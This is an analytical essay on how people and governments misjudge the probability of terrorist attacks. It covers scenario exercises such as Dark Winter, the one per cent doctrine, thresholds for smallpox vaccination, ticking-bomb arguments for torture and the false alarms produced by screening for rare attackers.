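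Even the lower price, $12.13, was high for the risk. It equals the expected payout only if the passenger has about a 1 in 8,200 chance of dying on the flight. Participants didn't actually pay, so the amounts may mean little. The order of the two prices is better evidence, and the paper also cites examples from real insurance markets that suggest the same mistakes.

The gap was larger for hospital insurance. People were willing to pay $89.10 for cover against hospitalisation for disease and $69.55 for accidents, but only $41.53 for hospitalisation for any reason. Together, the two narrow policies were priced at nearly four times the broad one.

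Johnson explains both results with support theory, which Tversky later developed with other psychologists. According to the theory, people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event it describes. A description that names specific possibilities brings more examples to mind, so the event seems more probable. Because of this unpacking effect, the probabilities people give to the parts of an event often add up to more than the probability they give to the whole.

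In a scenario exercise, people can give probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose officials ask a group to estimate separately how likely the next major attack is to mainly involve explosives, firearms, vehicles, aircraft or poison. If the answers are 40, 35, 25, 20 and 10 per cent, they add up to 130 per cent, although the attack can have only one main method.

The probabilities of several events can add up to more than 100 per cent without contradiction if the events can all happen. In Lugar's 2005 survey, the average answers for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks add up to well over 100 per cent, and all four could happen within the same ten years. The chance of at least one attack must still be below 100 per cent, so adding such figures together exaggerates the danger.

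The broad estimate can also be wrong. Johnson notes that people often overlook some risks, and that the ones they consider depend heavily on any list they are given. Naming specific attacks may therefore remind people of risks they had missed, but it may also inflate their overall estimate. A sensible precaution is to ask for the overall probability first, then ask about each kind of attack separately, and investigate any large gap between the overall estimate and the combined separate ones.

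The way analysts divide up an attack can therefore raise or lower their estimate of its likelihood. Dividing one plot into more steps tends to lower the estimate, as Mueller's 20 obstacles did for nuclear terrorism, while listing more kinds of plot tends to raise it. The experiments with forecasters and doctors show that experts make conjunction errors, but the insurance experiments used consumers, and none of the experiments tested terrorism analysts. Analysts are probably susceptible too, but the size of the effect among them is unknown.

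### Strong emotions and the odds

The people in those experiments had to judge the probabilities themselves, whereas Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee told their participants what the probabilities were. They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1 per cent and $10 when it was 99 per cent. When the bad outcome was losing $20, people would pay about 18 times as much to avoid a 99 per cent chance as a 1 per cent chance.

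In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When people were certain to get the prize they chose, 35 per cent preferred the kiss, but when they had only a 1 per cent chance of getting it, 70 per cent did. The researchers concluded that probabilities affect people differently when the outcome arouses strong feelings.

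In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people feeling strong emotions focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little attention to how likely it is, a tendency he called probability neglect. He did not claim that they ignore the odds completely, and he expected them to give the odds more attention when they could see a precaution's drawbacks. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), he argued that terrorists exploit this tendency to create fear out of proportion to the expected harm.

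In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) tested the idea by asking Harvard law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description, and others read that the cancer was gruesome and "eats away at the internal organs". The table shows the average answers.

| Risk of cancer removed | Plain description | Vivid description |
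|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $211 |

Students would pay four times as much to remove a risk ten times as large when it was described plainly, but hardly any more when it was described vividly. However, some groups had fewer than 20 students, and the highest answer available was "$800 or more". A student who would pay $200 to remove the smaller risk could not have offered ten times as much for the larger one, so the answer options may have hidden part of the difference.

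The evidence that emotion causes the neglect has weakened since. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2001 study, and it failed. With 7,218 participants instead of 40, 47 per cent preferred the kiss when it was unlikely and 51 per cent when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction to the original. The attempt tested only the kiss, so the electric-shock result might still hold.

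*A shocking experiment* (2007) reports that participants who chose between gambles with different chances of a real shock weighed the probabilities much as people do when they might lose money. *Valuing Money and Things* offers another explanation for the earlier results. People may pay less attention to the odds of any outcome that isn't money, frightening or not, because they can multiply $20 by 1 per cent but have no obvious way to multiply a shock or a kiss by 1 per cent.

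Other findings about emotion have held up better. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2021) repeated research on the affect heuristic, the tendency to let an overall good or bad feeling guide separate judgements. People who learn that a technology is riskier also tend to think it less useful, even if they learn nothing about its benefits. Feelings do influence judgements of risk, but it is doubtful that fear makes people almost blind to probability.

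People can also underestimate rare dangers. Johnson describes experiments by Weber, Shafir and Blais (2004) in which people who learned the odds by drawing cards from a deck gave rare outcomes too little weight, whereas people who read the odds usually give rare outcomes too much. Sunstein notes a similar pattern with earthquake insurance, which more people buy after an earthquake and then gradually give up as memories fade. The public could therefore worry too little after a long period without attacks, as well as too much after a vivid description of one.

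### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why some dangers frighten people more than others that kill far more people. In the 1978 research that began this work, he and his colleagues asked people to rate technological risks on qualities such as how new they were and whether people took them by choice. Two dimensions explained much of the pattern in the ratings. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) revisited this research in *What makes risk acceptable*.

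A hazard scores high on dread if people feel that they cannot control it, that it could kill many at once, and that it falls unfairly on those who gain nothing from it. It scores high on unfamiliarity if it is new, invisible, slow to show its effects or poorly understood. A car crash scores fairly low on both, while a biological attack would score high.

Slovic argued that an event can matter for what it suggests about the future as well as for the people it kills. A train crash may kill many passengers but change few people's view of railways. A nuclear reactor accident that kills nobody may still cause great alarm, because people take it as a warning that the technology is less safe than they thought.

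Raising an estimate of the risk after an attack can be sound reasoning. One attack that kills 3,000 people makes a rate of one every 20 years ten times as likely as before, relative to a rate of one every 200. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would now expect nearly 140 deaths a year, up from about 80. One more bathtub drowning, by contrast, barely changes estimates of how often such drownings happen.

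Someone who was already sure of the rate of attacks should hardly change their estimate after a new one. Dread is also a poor guide to whether an attack is a warning of more, because a frightening attack may have depended on a weakness that the authorities have since removed.

A survey from November 2001 suggests that the fear after the 11 September attacks was fairly specific to terrorism. For *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) asked 973 Americans to judge the chances of five events related to terrorism and three everyday risks over the next year. Living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center was related to people's answers about terrorism, but not to their answers about risks such as violent crime. If the attacks had made people nearby more anxious about everything, their answers about both kinds of risk should have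 differed from those of people farther away.

### How the public ranks risks

If people worried about terrorism only because they misjudged the danger, accurate statistics should change their priorities. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested the usual assumption that they do misjudge it. Friedman (2018), in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, surveyed Americans about 100 public risks. PoliSciData, a publisher of teaching materials for political science, reports that there were 3,000 respondents, and that the danger they perceived had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of people each risk killed. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.)

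Friedman concluded that people's priorities depend mainly on how much protection they think the victims deserve and whether they think the government should be involved. Nine measures of how respondents viewed the victims predicted their priorities better than perceived danger did, and this was true across political parties. On this account, a voter can know that falls kill more people than terrorists do and still want the government to do more about terrorism, for example because the victims of an attack did nothing to cause it.

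The correlation is strong evidence that people know roughly which risks are large and which are small, but weaker evidence about terrorism in particular. People could overestimate one risk out of 100 by a factor of 50 without changing the correlation much, and overestimating every risk tenfold would not change it at all. The survey also measured beliefs about deaths in general, not about the chance of an attack larger than any on record.

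People have other good reasons to care about more than the death toll. Murder is an injustice, unlike an accidental fall, and an attack can lead to repression, reprisals or war. Sunstein accepts that ordinary people sometimes rationally care about values that experts disregard. He also allows that it may be sensible to focus on the worst case when nobody can estimate its probability. *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks* adds that the uncertainty about terrorism is lopsided, with a long tail of tiny chances of extreme catastrophe. Someone who worries about more deaths than occur in a typical year may be allowing for those catastrophes.

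None of these reasons justifies ignoring the odds. Someone who thinks a death from terrorism is five times as bad as a death on the road should give it five times the weight, but should still value removing a 1 in 100,000 risk of it about ten times as much as removing a 1 in a million risk. Voters are entitled to differ from experts on how much an attack matters, because that is partly a moral question. But the likelihood of an attack is a question of fact, and the strength of public concern is not evidence of how likely one is.

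Public concern does not fully explain government spending. Friedman found that if the American defence budget takes money from health care, voters' preferences alone do not account for it.

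## When does an imagined attack justify a security measure?

Officials use imagined attacks to test how well they would respond, to show that a kind of attack is possible, and to argue for a security measure. Only the third use requires an estimate of how likely the attack is. If an exercise finds that a city's hospitals would run out of beds after a bombing, that finding holds even if a bombing is unlikely. One workable plan is enough to show that an attack is possible. But a security measure has downsides even if nobody attacks, so its value depends on the attack's probability. Confusion often begins when one person writes a scenario for an exercise and another uses it to argue for a policy.

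### Scenarios that test a response

A planning scenario is a detailed imagined attack or disaster that officials use to prepare or test a response, without claiming that it is likely. American federal agencies wrote 15 of them. The March 2006 edition of *National Planning Scenarios* begins with a 10-kiloton nuclear bomb and includes natural disasters such as a major earthquake. According to *Emergency Planning*, a government summary, the agencies wanted the fewest credible scenarios that would cover the range of tasks responders might face.

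Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* (2016) lists the expected consequences of attacks and other disasters. Terrorists who sprayed anthrax in a city would kill or injure 13,000 people. An influenza pandemic would kill 87,000 and put 300,000 in hospital. A nuclear bomb would force at least 450,000 people to leave their homes and contaminate 3,000 square miles. The table doesn't include likelihoods, although influenza pandemics recur and nuclear terrorism has never happened. Planners don't need likelihoods to estimate how many hospital beds a disaster would fill, but officials do need them to divide a budget between influenza and nuclear bombs. DHS's *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2011) defines risk by both likelihood and consequence.

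The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst case", which the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Under guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), this scenario must be "challenging yet plausible" and rest on evidence such as intelligence reports or historical precedent. Using the same standard for every risk helps officials avoid comparing the best case for one with the worst case for another. The public health agency UKHSA, which writes similar scenarios for diseases, stresses that they are not predictions of what is most likely to happen.

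Officials then place each risk in one of five bands: below 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1 per cent, 1 to 5 per cent, 5 to 25 per cent, and above 25 per cent. The percentage is the chance over two years for terrorism and other malicious threats, which change quickly, and over five years for everything else. The same percentage therefore means an annual chance about two and a half times as high for an attack as for a flood. The 1 to 5 per cent band, for example, is equivalent to about 0.5 to 2.5 per cent a year for an attack and 0.2 to 1 per cent a year for a flood.

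The lowest probability band is too wide to settle arguments about catastrophic attacks. It includes both an attack with a 1 in 600 chance over two years and one with a 1 in a million chance. This matters less for emergency planning, because the government mostly prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. Planners still need a rough idea of what is likely to choose exercises, but a poor choice wastes little if the exercise also improves the response to a more probable disaster.

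### A failure of imagination?

Several officials had imagined something very similar to the 11 September attacks before they happened, according to the 9/11 Commission's chapter *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004). This suggests that the problem was more complicated than a lack of imagination. The Commission's final report nevertheless made the best-known case for imagining attacks that have never happened, concluding that "the most important failure was one of imagination" (quoted in Fox News' *9/11 Report Urges Communication*).

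In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, ran an exercise in which terrorists filled a small jet with explosives in Atlanta and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to tell them when they could shoot. There was no procedure for asking him, and nobody created one afterwards. In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration included a suicide hijacking in a list of possible al-Qaeda operations. They thought it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea.

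More imagination alone would probably not have helped. Clarke told the commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings. The commission instead recommended a method that American intelligence had developed after Pearl Harbor. Analysts think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack, identify the signs that would precede it, collect intelligence on those signs, and prepare defences against the most dangerous possibilities.

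The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not done this analysis for aircraft. The commission believed that it would soon have identified the plotters' main difficulty, finding a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been an obvious sign to watch for. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorists' interest in flight training in Arizona, and in August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The CIA's director received a briefing on the arrest headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but the briefing had no effect on warnings.

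A scenario used in this way does not need a precise probability. It gives investigators a reason to treat an odd report as important, and following up two reports about flight schools would have taken little effort. However, the commission already knew which scenario mattered, and it acknowledged the danger of hindsight. Analysts in 2000 would have needed similar lists of signs for truck bombs, boats, poisons and much else, and each list would have produced its own leads. Even Clarke asked his superiors to imagine hundreds of dead Americans, not thousands, in a note a week before the attacks.

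### Movie-plot threats

In New Internationalist, the security writer Bruce Schneier defines a "movie-plot threat" as an overly specific attack scenario. His examples include terrorists who spray anthrax from crop dusters or contaminate the milk supply. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005), he objected to defending against one such plot at a time. Airports banned small blades after the 11 September hijackers used them, and passengers had to take off their shoes after another man hid explosives in his. Schneier wrote that such measures work only "if we guess right", and that terrorists who find the underground guarded can bomb a bus.

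Suppose attackers regard 50 crowded places as equally good targets, and guards at one of them would stop any attack there. The guards have a 1 in 50 chance of being in the right place if the attackers choose at random, and no chance if the attackers can see them and go elsewhere. An investigative unit that catches one in ten groups before they attack prevents 10 per cent of attacks, whatever the targets. Schneier would therefore spend more on intelligence, investigation and emergency response. He attributes the preference for visible defences to politics and to officials' fear of being asked why they left a particular target unprotected.

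Some targets, though, are more attractive than others. Schneier accepts that aircraft are special because a small bomb can kill everyone on board, so a measure that makes a bomber switch from an airliner to a bus can still save lives. His advice is strongest for places such as shopping centres and restaurants, where an attacker could easily choose another target.

Schneier and the commission also disagree less than their slogans suggest. The commission was mainly asking investigators to imagine possible plots, which they need to do to know what to look for. It did list some specific defences against suicide hijackings, such as stronger cockpit doors, but a door that keeps hijackers out works whatever they plan to do with the aircraft. A measure inspired by one plot can be good if it works against a class of attacks.

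Schneier (2009), in *Research on Movie-Plot Threats*, points to a paper by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger on choosing which hypothetical attacks to worry about. They propose first asking whether existing security already covers a new threat, then asking which of the remaining threats attackers are most likely to carry out successfully. This method rules out many scenarios with little effort, but someone must still judge how likely the rest are.

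### The one per cent doctrine

In late 2001 American intelligence learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met al-Qaeda's leaders. One of the scientists had helped to found a group that, according to a Libyan informant, had offered to help Libya build nuclear weapons. Dick Cheney said that if there was even a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear bomb, officials had to "treat it as a certainty" when they decided how to respond. The quotation comes from a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind, and Jeremy Waldron discusses it in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (London Review of Books). *Doctrinal Errors* (The American Prospect) describes how the remark became a general rule that guided American policy for years. *Who's Counting* (Paulos, 2006) attributes a broader version of the rule to Suskind's account, one that covers any 1 per cent chance of "the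 unimaginable".

Cheney was right that a government should not wait until an attack is more likely than not. If a nuclear bomb would kill 100,000 people, a 1 per cent chance of one is an expected loss of 1,000 deaths, enough to justify an urgent and expensive investigation. The break-even probability depends on how much harm the action does compared with the harm it prevents. Counting only lives, and assuming that the action would succeed:

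act if p > C / L

A security measure is worthwhile only if it can be expected to save more lives than it takes. The expected number saved is the number of people the attack would kill multiplied by the chance that the threat is real. An investigation that kills nobody can therefore be worthwhile at a probability far below 1 per cent, but a military strike that would kill 5,000 people to prevent 100,000 deaths is worthwhile only above 5 per cent. At 1 per cent, the strike would kill five people for each life it could be expected to save. Treating that 1 per cent chance as a certainty makes the strike look like an easy choice, because it means comparing 5,000 deaths with 100,000.

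The doctrine gets worse when there are many threats. Suppose officials know of 200 separate threats, each with a 1 per cent chance of being real, so that on average two are. Under the doctrine, officials must respond fully to all 200 and have no reason to deal first with another threat that has a 60 per cent chance of being real. If each response also has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster of the same size, for example by starting a war in which a government loses control of its weapons, 200 responses will cause two disasters on average and prevent at most two. The doctrine also contradicts itself in this case, because it both requires each response and forbids it once the 1 per cent chance that the response will cause a disaster is treated as a certainty too.

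Supporters of the doctrine can answer that environmental policy often follows similar reasoning. Under the precautionary principle, governments should protect the public from a plausible danger before anyone has proved it. Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, argued in Cato Unbound's *The Precautionary Principle* (2010) that people who accept this for global warming should accept it for terrorism if they concede that a catastrophic attack is plausible. Bertram (2008), in *The one per cent doctrine*, complained, conversely, that the American government had not treated possible climate disasters as certain.

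Both complaints about inconsistency are fair, but consistency alone doesn't set the threshold for acting. Precaution in either field can require small sacrifices or very large ones. *Precaution against Terrorism*, an article in the Journal of Risk Research, describes the American security strategy of September 2002 as a precautionary principle for terrorism. The strategy called for attacking potential enemies before a threat was imminent, and put the burden on "rogue" states to show that they had no weapons of mass destruction. The invasion of Iraq followed six months later. Investigators found no stockpiles, and the war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and far more Iraqis. A precaution on that scale needs at least as much scrutiny as the danger it is meant to prevent.

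In *The Terrible 'Ifs'*, Benjamin Friedman (2008) argued that cost-benefit analysis is useful even when uncertainty remains, because it forces people to acknowledge all the potential costs. He was replying to the claim that uncertainty makes such analysis impossible. Someone who can't say whether a threat has a 0.1 or a 3 per cent chance of occurring can still work out that a strike is justified only if the chance is above 5 per cent.

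### The Dark Winter exercise

On 22 and 23 June 2001, former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington for Dark Winter, an exercise simulating a smallpox attack. They played the members of the National Security Council, with Sam Nunn as president. In *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002), O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby explain that they built the exercise to examine the decision-making challenges policymakers would face after a bioterrorist attack.

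Smallpox killed about 30 per cent of its victims before vaccination eradicated it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* is set in December 2002, when doctors confirm smallpox cases in Oklahoma City. Within two weeks, the disease reaches 25 states and 15 other countries. The players have 12 million doses of vaccine for a country of more than 280 million people. Hospitals have no spare capacity, and federal and state officials disagree about who is in charge.

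The vaccine shortage was real in 2001 and would have been a problem in almost any large smallpox outbreak. Nunn had good reason to tell Congress, a month after the Dark Winter exercise, that the attack was imaginary but the lack of preparation was "a real emergency". The predicted number of victims was much less certain. In the scenario, attacks on three shopping centres could lead to three million infections and one million deaths, according to Scientific American. Many scientists found the scenario too extreme, but Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, referred to it several times.

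Critics of the smallpox exercise *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001) objected mainly to its assumption that each patient would infect ten others. In the script, a briefer tells the players that one case had historically infected 13 to 20 people. Milton Leitenberg, a specialist in biological weapons, put the historical average at three, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006). The National Academies found that a patient seldom infected as many as five others. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) assumed three. *Transmission Patterns of Smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War and found a median of two for the first round of transmission. Most of the outbreaks had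 fewer than five cases.

A small change in this number has a large effect because the change compounds with every round. The table shows a hypothetical attack that infects 3,000 people, after which the disease spreads unchecked for three rounds and kills 30 per cent of patients.

| People infected by each patient | Total infections | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 million | 1 million |
| 5 | 468,000 | 140,000 |
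| 3 | 120,000 | 36,000 |
| 2 | 45,000 | 13,500 |

One published estimate supports a figure of ten for the start of an outbreak. The epidemiologists Gani and Leach estimated that each patient would infect four to six others in a modern population, but 10 to 12 early on, according to CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12*. They thought estimates of around two were too low because those estimates did not account for the immunity many people had at the time. The designers of Dark Winter similarly argued that about 80 per cent of Americans were susceptible by 2001, far more than when vaccination was routine, and that people travelled more.

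A rate of ten is much harder to defend for round after round of infection, because people avoid infection and doctors isolate patients once they know what the disease is. Gani and Leach found that estimates between 10 and 20 came from unusual outbreaks. A 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia influenced the exercise, but the anthropologist Ronald Barrett objects that it was a poor guide to a modern American city because it mainly affected marginalised Kosovan Albanians, who had little access to public health services. Still, the rates in Bhatnagar and colleagues' review ranged from 0 to 38, and a planner who prepared only for the median would be unready for a bad outbreak.

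A pessimistic rate is acceptable, and may even be useful, for testing how officials share out scarce vaccine. It becomes a serious flaw when somebody cites the million deaths as a reason to vaccinate people before any attack. That argument also depends on how likely terrorists are to obtain and spread the virus, and the exercise was designed on the assumption that they could. Leitenberg criticised a later exercise, Atlantic Storm, for assuming that terrorists could easily make and disperse a dry smallpox powder, which neither the American nor the Soviet weapons programme had managed.

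### Who should have had the smallpox vaccine?

The smallpox vaccine contains a live virus and occasionally kills people. Vaccinating in advance therefore means accepting a few near-certain deaths in return for protection against an attack that may never come. Bozzette, Boer and colleagues (2003), in *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy*, estimated how many deaths vaccination would cause and how many it would prevent. They modelled several attacks, using transmission rates from outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War.

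If the authorities isolated patients and vaccinated their contacts after an attack, but vaccinated nobody beforehand, the model predicted seven deaths from a laboratory release, 19 if infected people spread the virus deliberately, and 300 from an attack on a building. For an attack on airports, it predicted 2,735 deaths in a milder version and 54,729 in a severe one. It also predicted that vaccinating health workers across the country in advance would cause 25 deaths, and that vaccinating the public as well would raise the total to 482.

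They then calculated how likely an attack would have to be for advance vaccination of health workers to prevent more deaths than it caused. The threshold was 22 per cent for the attack on a building and 0.2 per cent, or 1 in 500, for the severe airport attack. Each threshold is the number of deaths from the vaccine, 25, divided by the number of lives it would save in that attack. In the model, vaccination would therefore save roughly 114 lives in the building attack (25 / 0.22) and 12,500 in the airport attack (25 / 0.002). People take the vaccine's risk once, so the thresholds should be compared with the chance of an attack at any time while their protection lasts, not the chance in a single year.

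Vaccinating the public as well, which would cause another 457 deaths, was much harder to justify. If only health workers had been vaccinated beforehand, the severe airport attack would still kill about 42,000 people. Even if vaccinating the public saved all of them, it would save more lives than it took only if the chance of the attack was above 1.1 per cent (457 / 42,000). The real threshold was higher because vaccination would not save everyone. Under the one per cent doctrine, a 1 per cent chance of the attack would require mass vaccination, even though the vaccine would be expected to kill more people than it saved.

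The model did not estimate the chance of an attack, and people who accepted it still disagreed about what to do. In Relias Media's *RAND study*, Bozzette said that most critics disputed the conclusions rather than the model. Health professionals tended to think the government's plan too aggressive, while defence analysts thought it not aggressive enough. He also believed vaccination would deter attackers, which would be a further benefit if true. The thresholds had at least narrowed the argument, because anyone who wanted to vaccinate health workers because of a possible airport attack had to believe its chance was above 1 in 500, and could give reasons for that belief.

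In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a programme to vaccinate up to 500,000 health workers and emergency responders against smallpox. Vaccination was voluntary, and many doubted that the danger justified the risk or worried about who would compensate them if the vaccine made them ill. By the end of October 2003 fewer than 40,000 had taken part. Doctors reported inflammation of the heart or its lining, a complication that planners had not expected, in about 20 people, or roughly 1 in 2,000 of those vaccinated. Three people died after vaccination, though investigators did not establish that the vaccine had killed them.

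Neither the low turnout nor the absence of a smallpox attack since then shows that the volunteers judged the danger correctly. The more important weakness of vaccinating in advance was that the government had a less harmful option. The vaccine works even three or four days after exposure, so a stockpile and a plan to distribute it quickly offer much of the protection without harming anybody until there is an attack. Dark Winter had exposed the vaccine shortage, so it was a good argument for a stockpile, but it was a much weaker argument for vaccinating people in advance.

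### The ticking bomb

The ticking-bomb argument uses an imagined attack to defend torture. In the imagined case, the police have captured a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. The bomb will kill thousands of people within hours, he refuses to say where it is, and torture is the only way to make him talk. Many people agree that the police should torture him, and therefore that torture is not always wrong. Some then conclude that the law should allow torture.

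The ticking-bomb story assumes that the police have the right person, that he knows where the bomb is, that there is time to find and disarm it once he talks, that torture will make him tell the truth in time, and that nothing else will. A real interrogator would be uncertain about all five. If each assumption has an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is 3 per cent.

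A low probability alone does not defeat the argument, because a 3 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people is still an expected 30 lives. But anyone who accepts torture on those terms accepts that it will usually achieve nothing and that some of the victims will be innocent. The legal philosopher David Luban made this point in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005), where he asked whether a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives, or ten expected lives, would permit the torture of up to nine people. Many who accept the original story would refuse, which suggests that they accepted it because the prisoner was certainly guilty. Bertram noticed that the one per cent doctrine does not require even that certainty, since a 1 per cent chance that there is a bomb and that the prisoner knows about it would be enough.

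Henry Shue, another philosopher, had conceded in his 1978 essay *Torture* that torture might be permissible in a case exactly like the story. He doubted that real cases were like it, warned that "artificial cases make bad ethics", and pointed out that a prisoner who knows nothing can't end the torture by talking. In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006) he took a harder line, arguing that the story gives interrogators a certainty they never have and leaves out the organisation that torture needs. Someone has to train the torturers and keep them in practice, so a government can't save torture for a single emergency. Luban similarly objected that torture is an institution with its own training and routines.

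Israel's experience supports them. In 1987 an official commission approved "moderate" physical pressure in interrogations, partly because of ticking-bomb reasoning. By the late 1990s the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem estimated that interrogators were using such methods on the large majority of the Palestinians they questioned. B'Tselem was campaigning against the practice, but even a much lower share would far exceed the number of prisoners who could have known about an imminent bombing. In 1999 Israel's Supreme Court banned these methods, though it allowed interrogators facing prosecution to argue that the methods had been necessary in an emergency.

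Defenders answer that critics have mistaken the purpose of the story. The philosopher Fritz Allhoff, for instance, uses it to test the principle that torture is wrong in every possible circumstance, which a single imaginable exception would refute. Unrealistic details then matter no more than in any other thought experiment. This is a good reply to somebody who holds the absolute principle, and Shue more or less accepted it in 1978. But it does not support a law or a policy, because a person can believe that one act of torture would be justified and still think that any law permitting torture would do more harm than good.

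Defenders of a policy need other arguments. In *Why Terrorism Works* (2002), the lawyer Alan Dershowitz argued that governments facing such a threat would torture people anyway, so requiring a judge's warrant would be better than letting them do it in secret. Warrants might make torture rarer, but they might also make it respectable, and judges may be reluctant to refuse when an official tells them that thousands of people are about to die. No modern democracy has tried the system, so there is no record of its effects.

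Some defenders also say real cases can come close to the story. In 2002 police in Frankfurt threatened a kidnapper, Magnus Gäfgen, with severe pain unless he revealed where he had hidden an 11-year-old boy. They had the right man, he knew the answer, and the threat quickly made him talk, but the boy was already dead. The case shows that several of the assumptions can be true at once, but the police knew there had been a kidnapping and had watched Gäfgen after he collected the ransom. Interrogators who suspect an unknown plot have much less evidence.

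### Tests for an argument from a scenario

A scenario in which everything goes right for the attackers does not show how likely the attack is, or how likely it would have to be to justify a security measure. Anyone who uses an imagined attack to argue for a measure should therefore give the attack's probability over a stated period. If the evidence is too poor for an estimate, they can give the break-even probability instead, as Bozzette and colleagues did, and explain why they think the true probability is higher.

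The measure also has to do better than the alternatives. Almost any precaution looks good compared with doing nothing, so the useful comparison is with the cheapest option that would achieve most of the same benefit. For smallpox, that option was a stockpile of vaccine, and for many of Schneier's movie-plot threats it would be better investigation or faster ambulances.

Analysts should imagine a security measure's side effects as carefully as the attack it is meant to prevent. After 11 September, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors that hijackers could not force open. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out behind such a door and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The doors may still prevent more deaths than they cause, but an analyst who had imagined only hijackers in the cabin would have estimated that they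 cause none.

Finally, the argument should include everyone the measure will apply to, not only the imagined attacker. Suppose a law allows torture only when a bomb is about to explode, and this happens once in ten years. If 1,000 interrogators each believe once a year that they face such a case, they will use the law 10,000 times for every real bomb.

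## Why does screening for rare attackers produce mostly false alarms?

Governments screen airline passengers, prisoners, schoolchildren, and phone and travel records for signs of future terrorism. Hardly any of the people screened will ever attack anyone, so even a very accurate method will flag many more harmless people (false positives) than attackers.

### A test that is 99 per cent accurate

Suppose 100 people in a country of 60 million will carry out an attack, and a test gives the right answer for 99 per cent of attackers and 99 per cent of harmless people. It flags 99 of the 100 attackers, but it also flags 1 per cent of everybody else, or about 600,000 people. Only about 1 in 6,000 of the people it flags is an attacker.

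Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

P(attacker, given a flag) = P(flag, given attacker) × P(attacker) / P(flag)

P(flag) is the probability of any flag, true or false. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 99 (99 per cent divided by 1 per cent). The odds before the test were 1 to 600,000, and multiplying them by 99 gives odds of about 1 to 6,000 after a flag.

The test flags 99 per cent of attackers, but less than 0.02 per cent of the people it flags are attackers. These two figures are easy to confuse. Flagging the one attacker it misses would hardly change the second figure, because that would add one true alarm to 600,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be true, the test could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 600,000.

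### Narrowing the group

Screening works much better in a group where attackers are more common. If teachers, relatives and police officers refer 50,000 people, of whom 1 in 1,000 will attack, about 9 per cent of the same test's alarms will be true.

| | Whole population | Referred group |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 60 million | 50,000 |
| Attackers among them | 100 | 50 |
| Attackers flagged | 99 | about 50 |
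| Harmless people flagged | 600,000 | 500 |
| Chance that a flagged person is an attacker | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Attackers missed, out of 100 | 1 | about 50 |

The referrals narrow the search more than the test does, because attackers are 600 times as common among the people referred as in the population. But nobody referred the other 50 attackers, so the test cannot find them. A terrorist group can make this problem worse by recruiting people with no record.

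The 9 per cent figure also holds only if the test adds new information. If a teacher refers a boy for watching execution videos, and the test then gives him a high score for watching them, the score mostly repeats what the teacher already reported.

Britain's Prevent programme narrows the group in this way. Schools, doctors, police and others refer people they fear may be drawn into terrorism. Police assess each case and pass some to a local Channel panel, which can offer mentoring and other support. According to the Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' Report* (2026), police have assessed more than 66,000 referrals since 2015. Panels considered over 12,850 of them, and more than 5,700 people agreed to take part.

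In *Lessons for Prevent* (2025), Lord Anderson, then the programme's interim commissioner, reports that Channel took on 512 of the 6,922 people referred in 2023–24, or 7 per cent. The other referrals were not all mistakes, because Prevent is meant to find people who may need help, and police directed most of the cases they turned down to other services. But nearly all referrals are wrong if treated as predictions of an attack. Anderson writes that only a tiny proportion of those referred will turn to terrorism, and that they can be identified only in hindsight.

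### Watching passengers at airports
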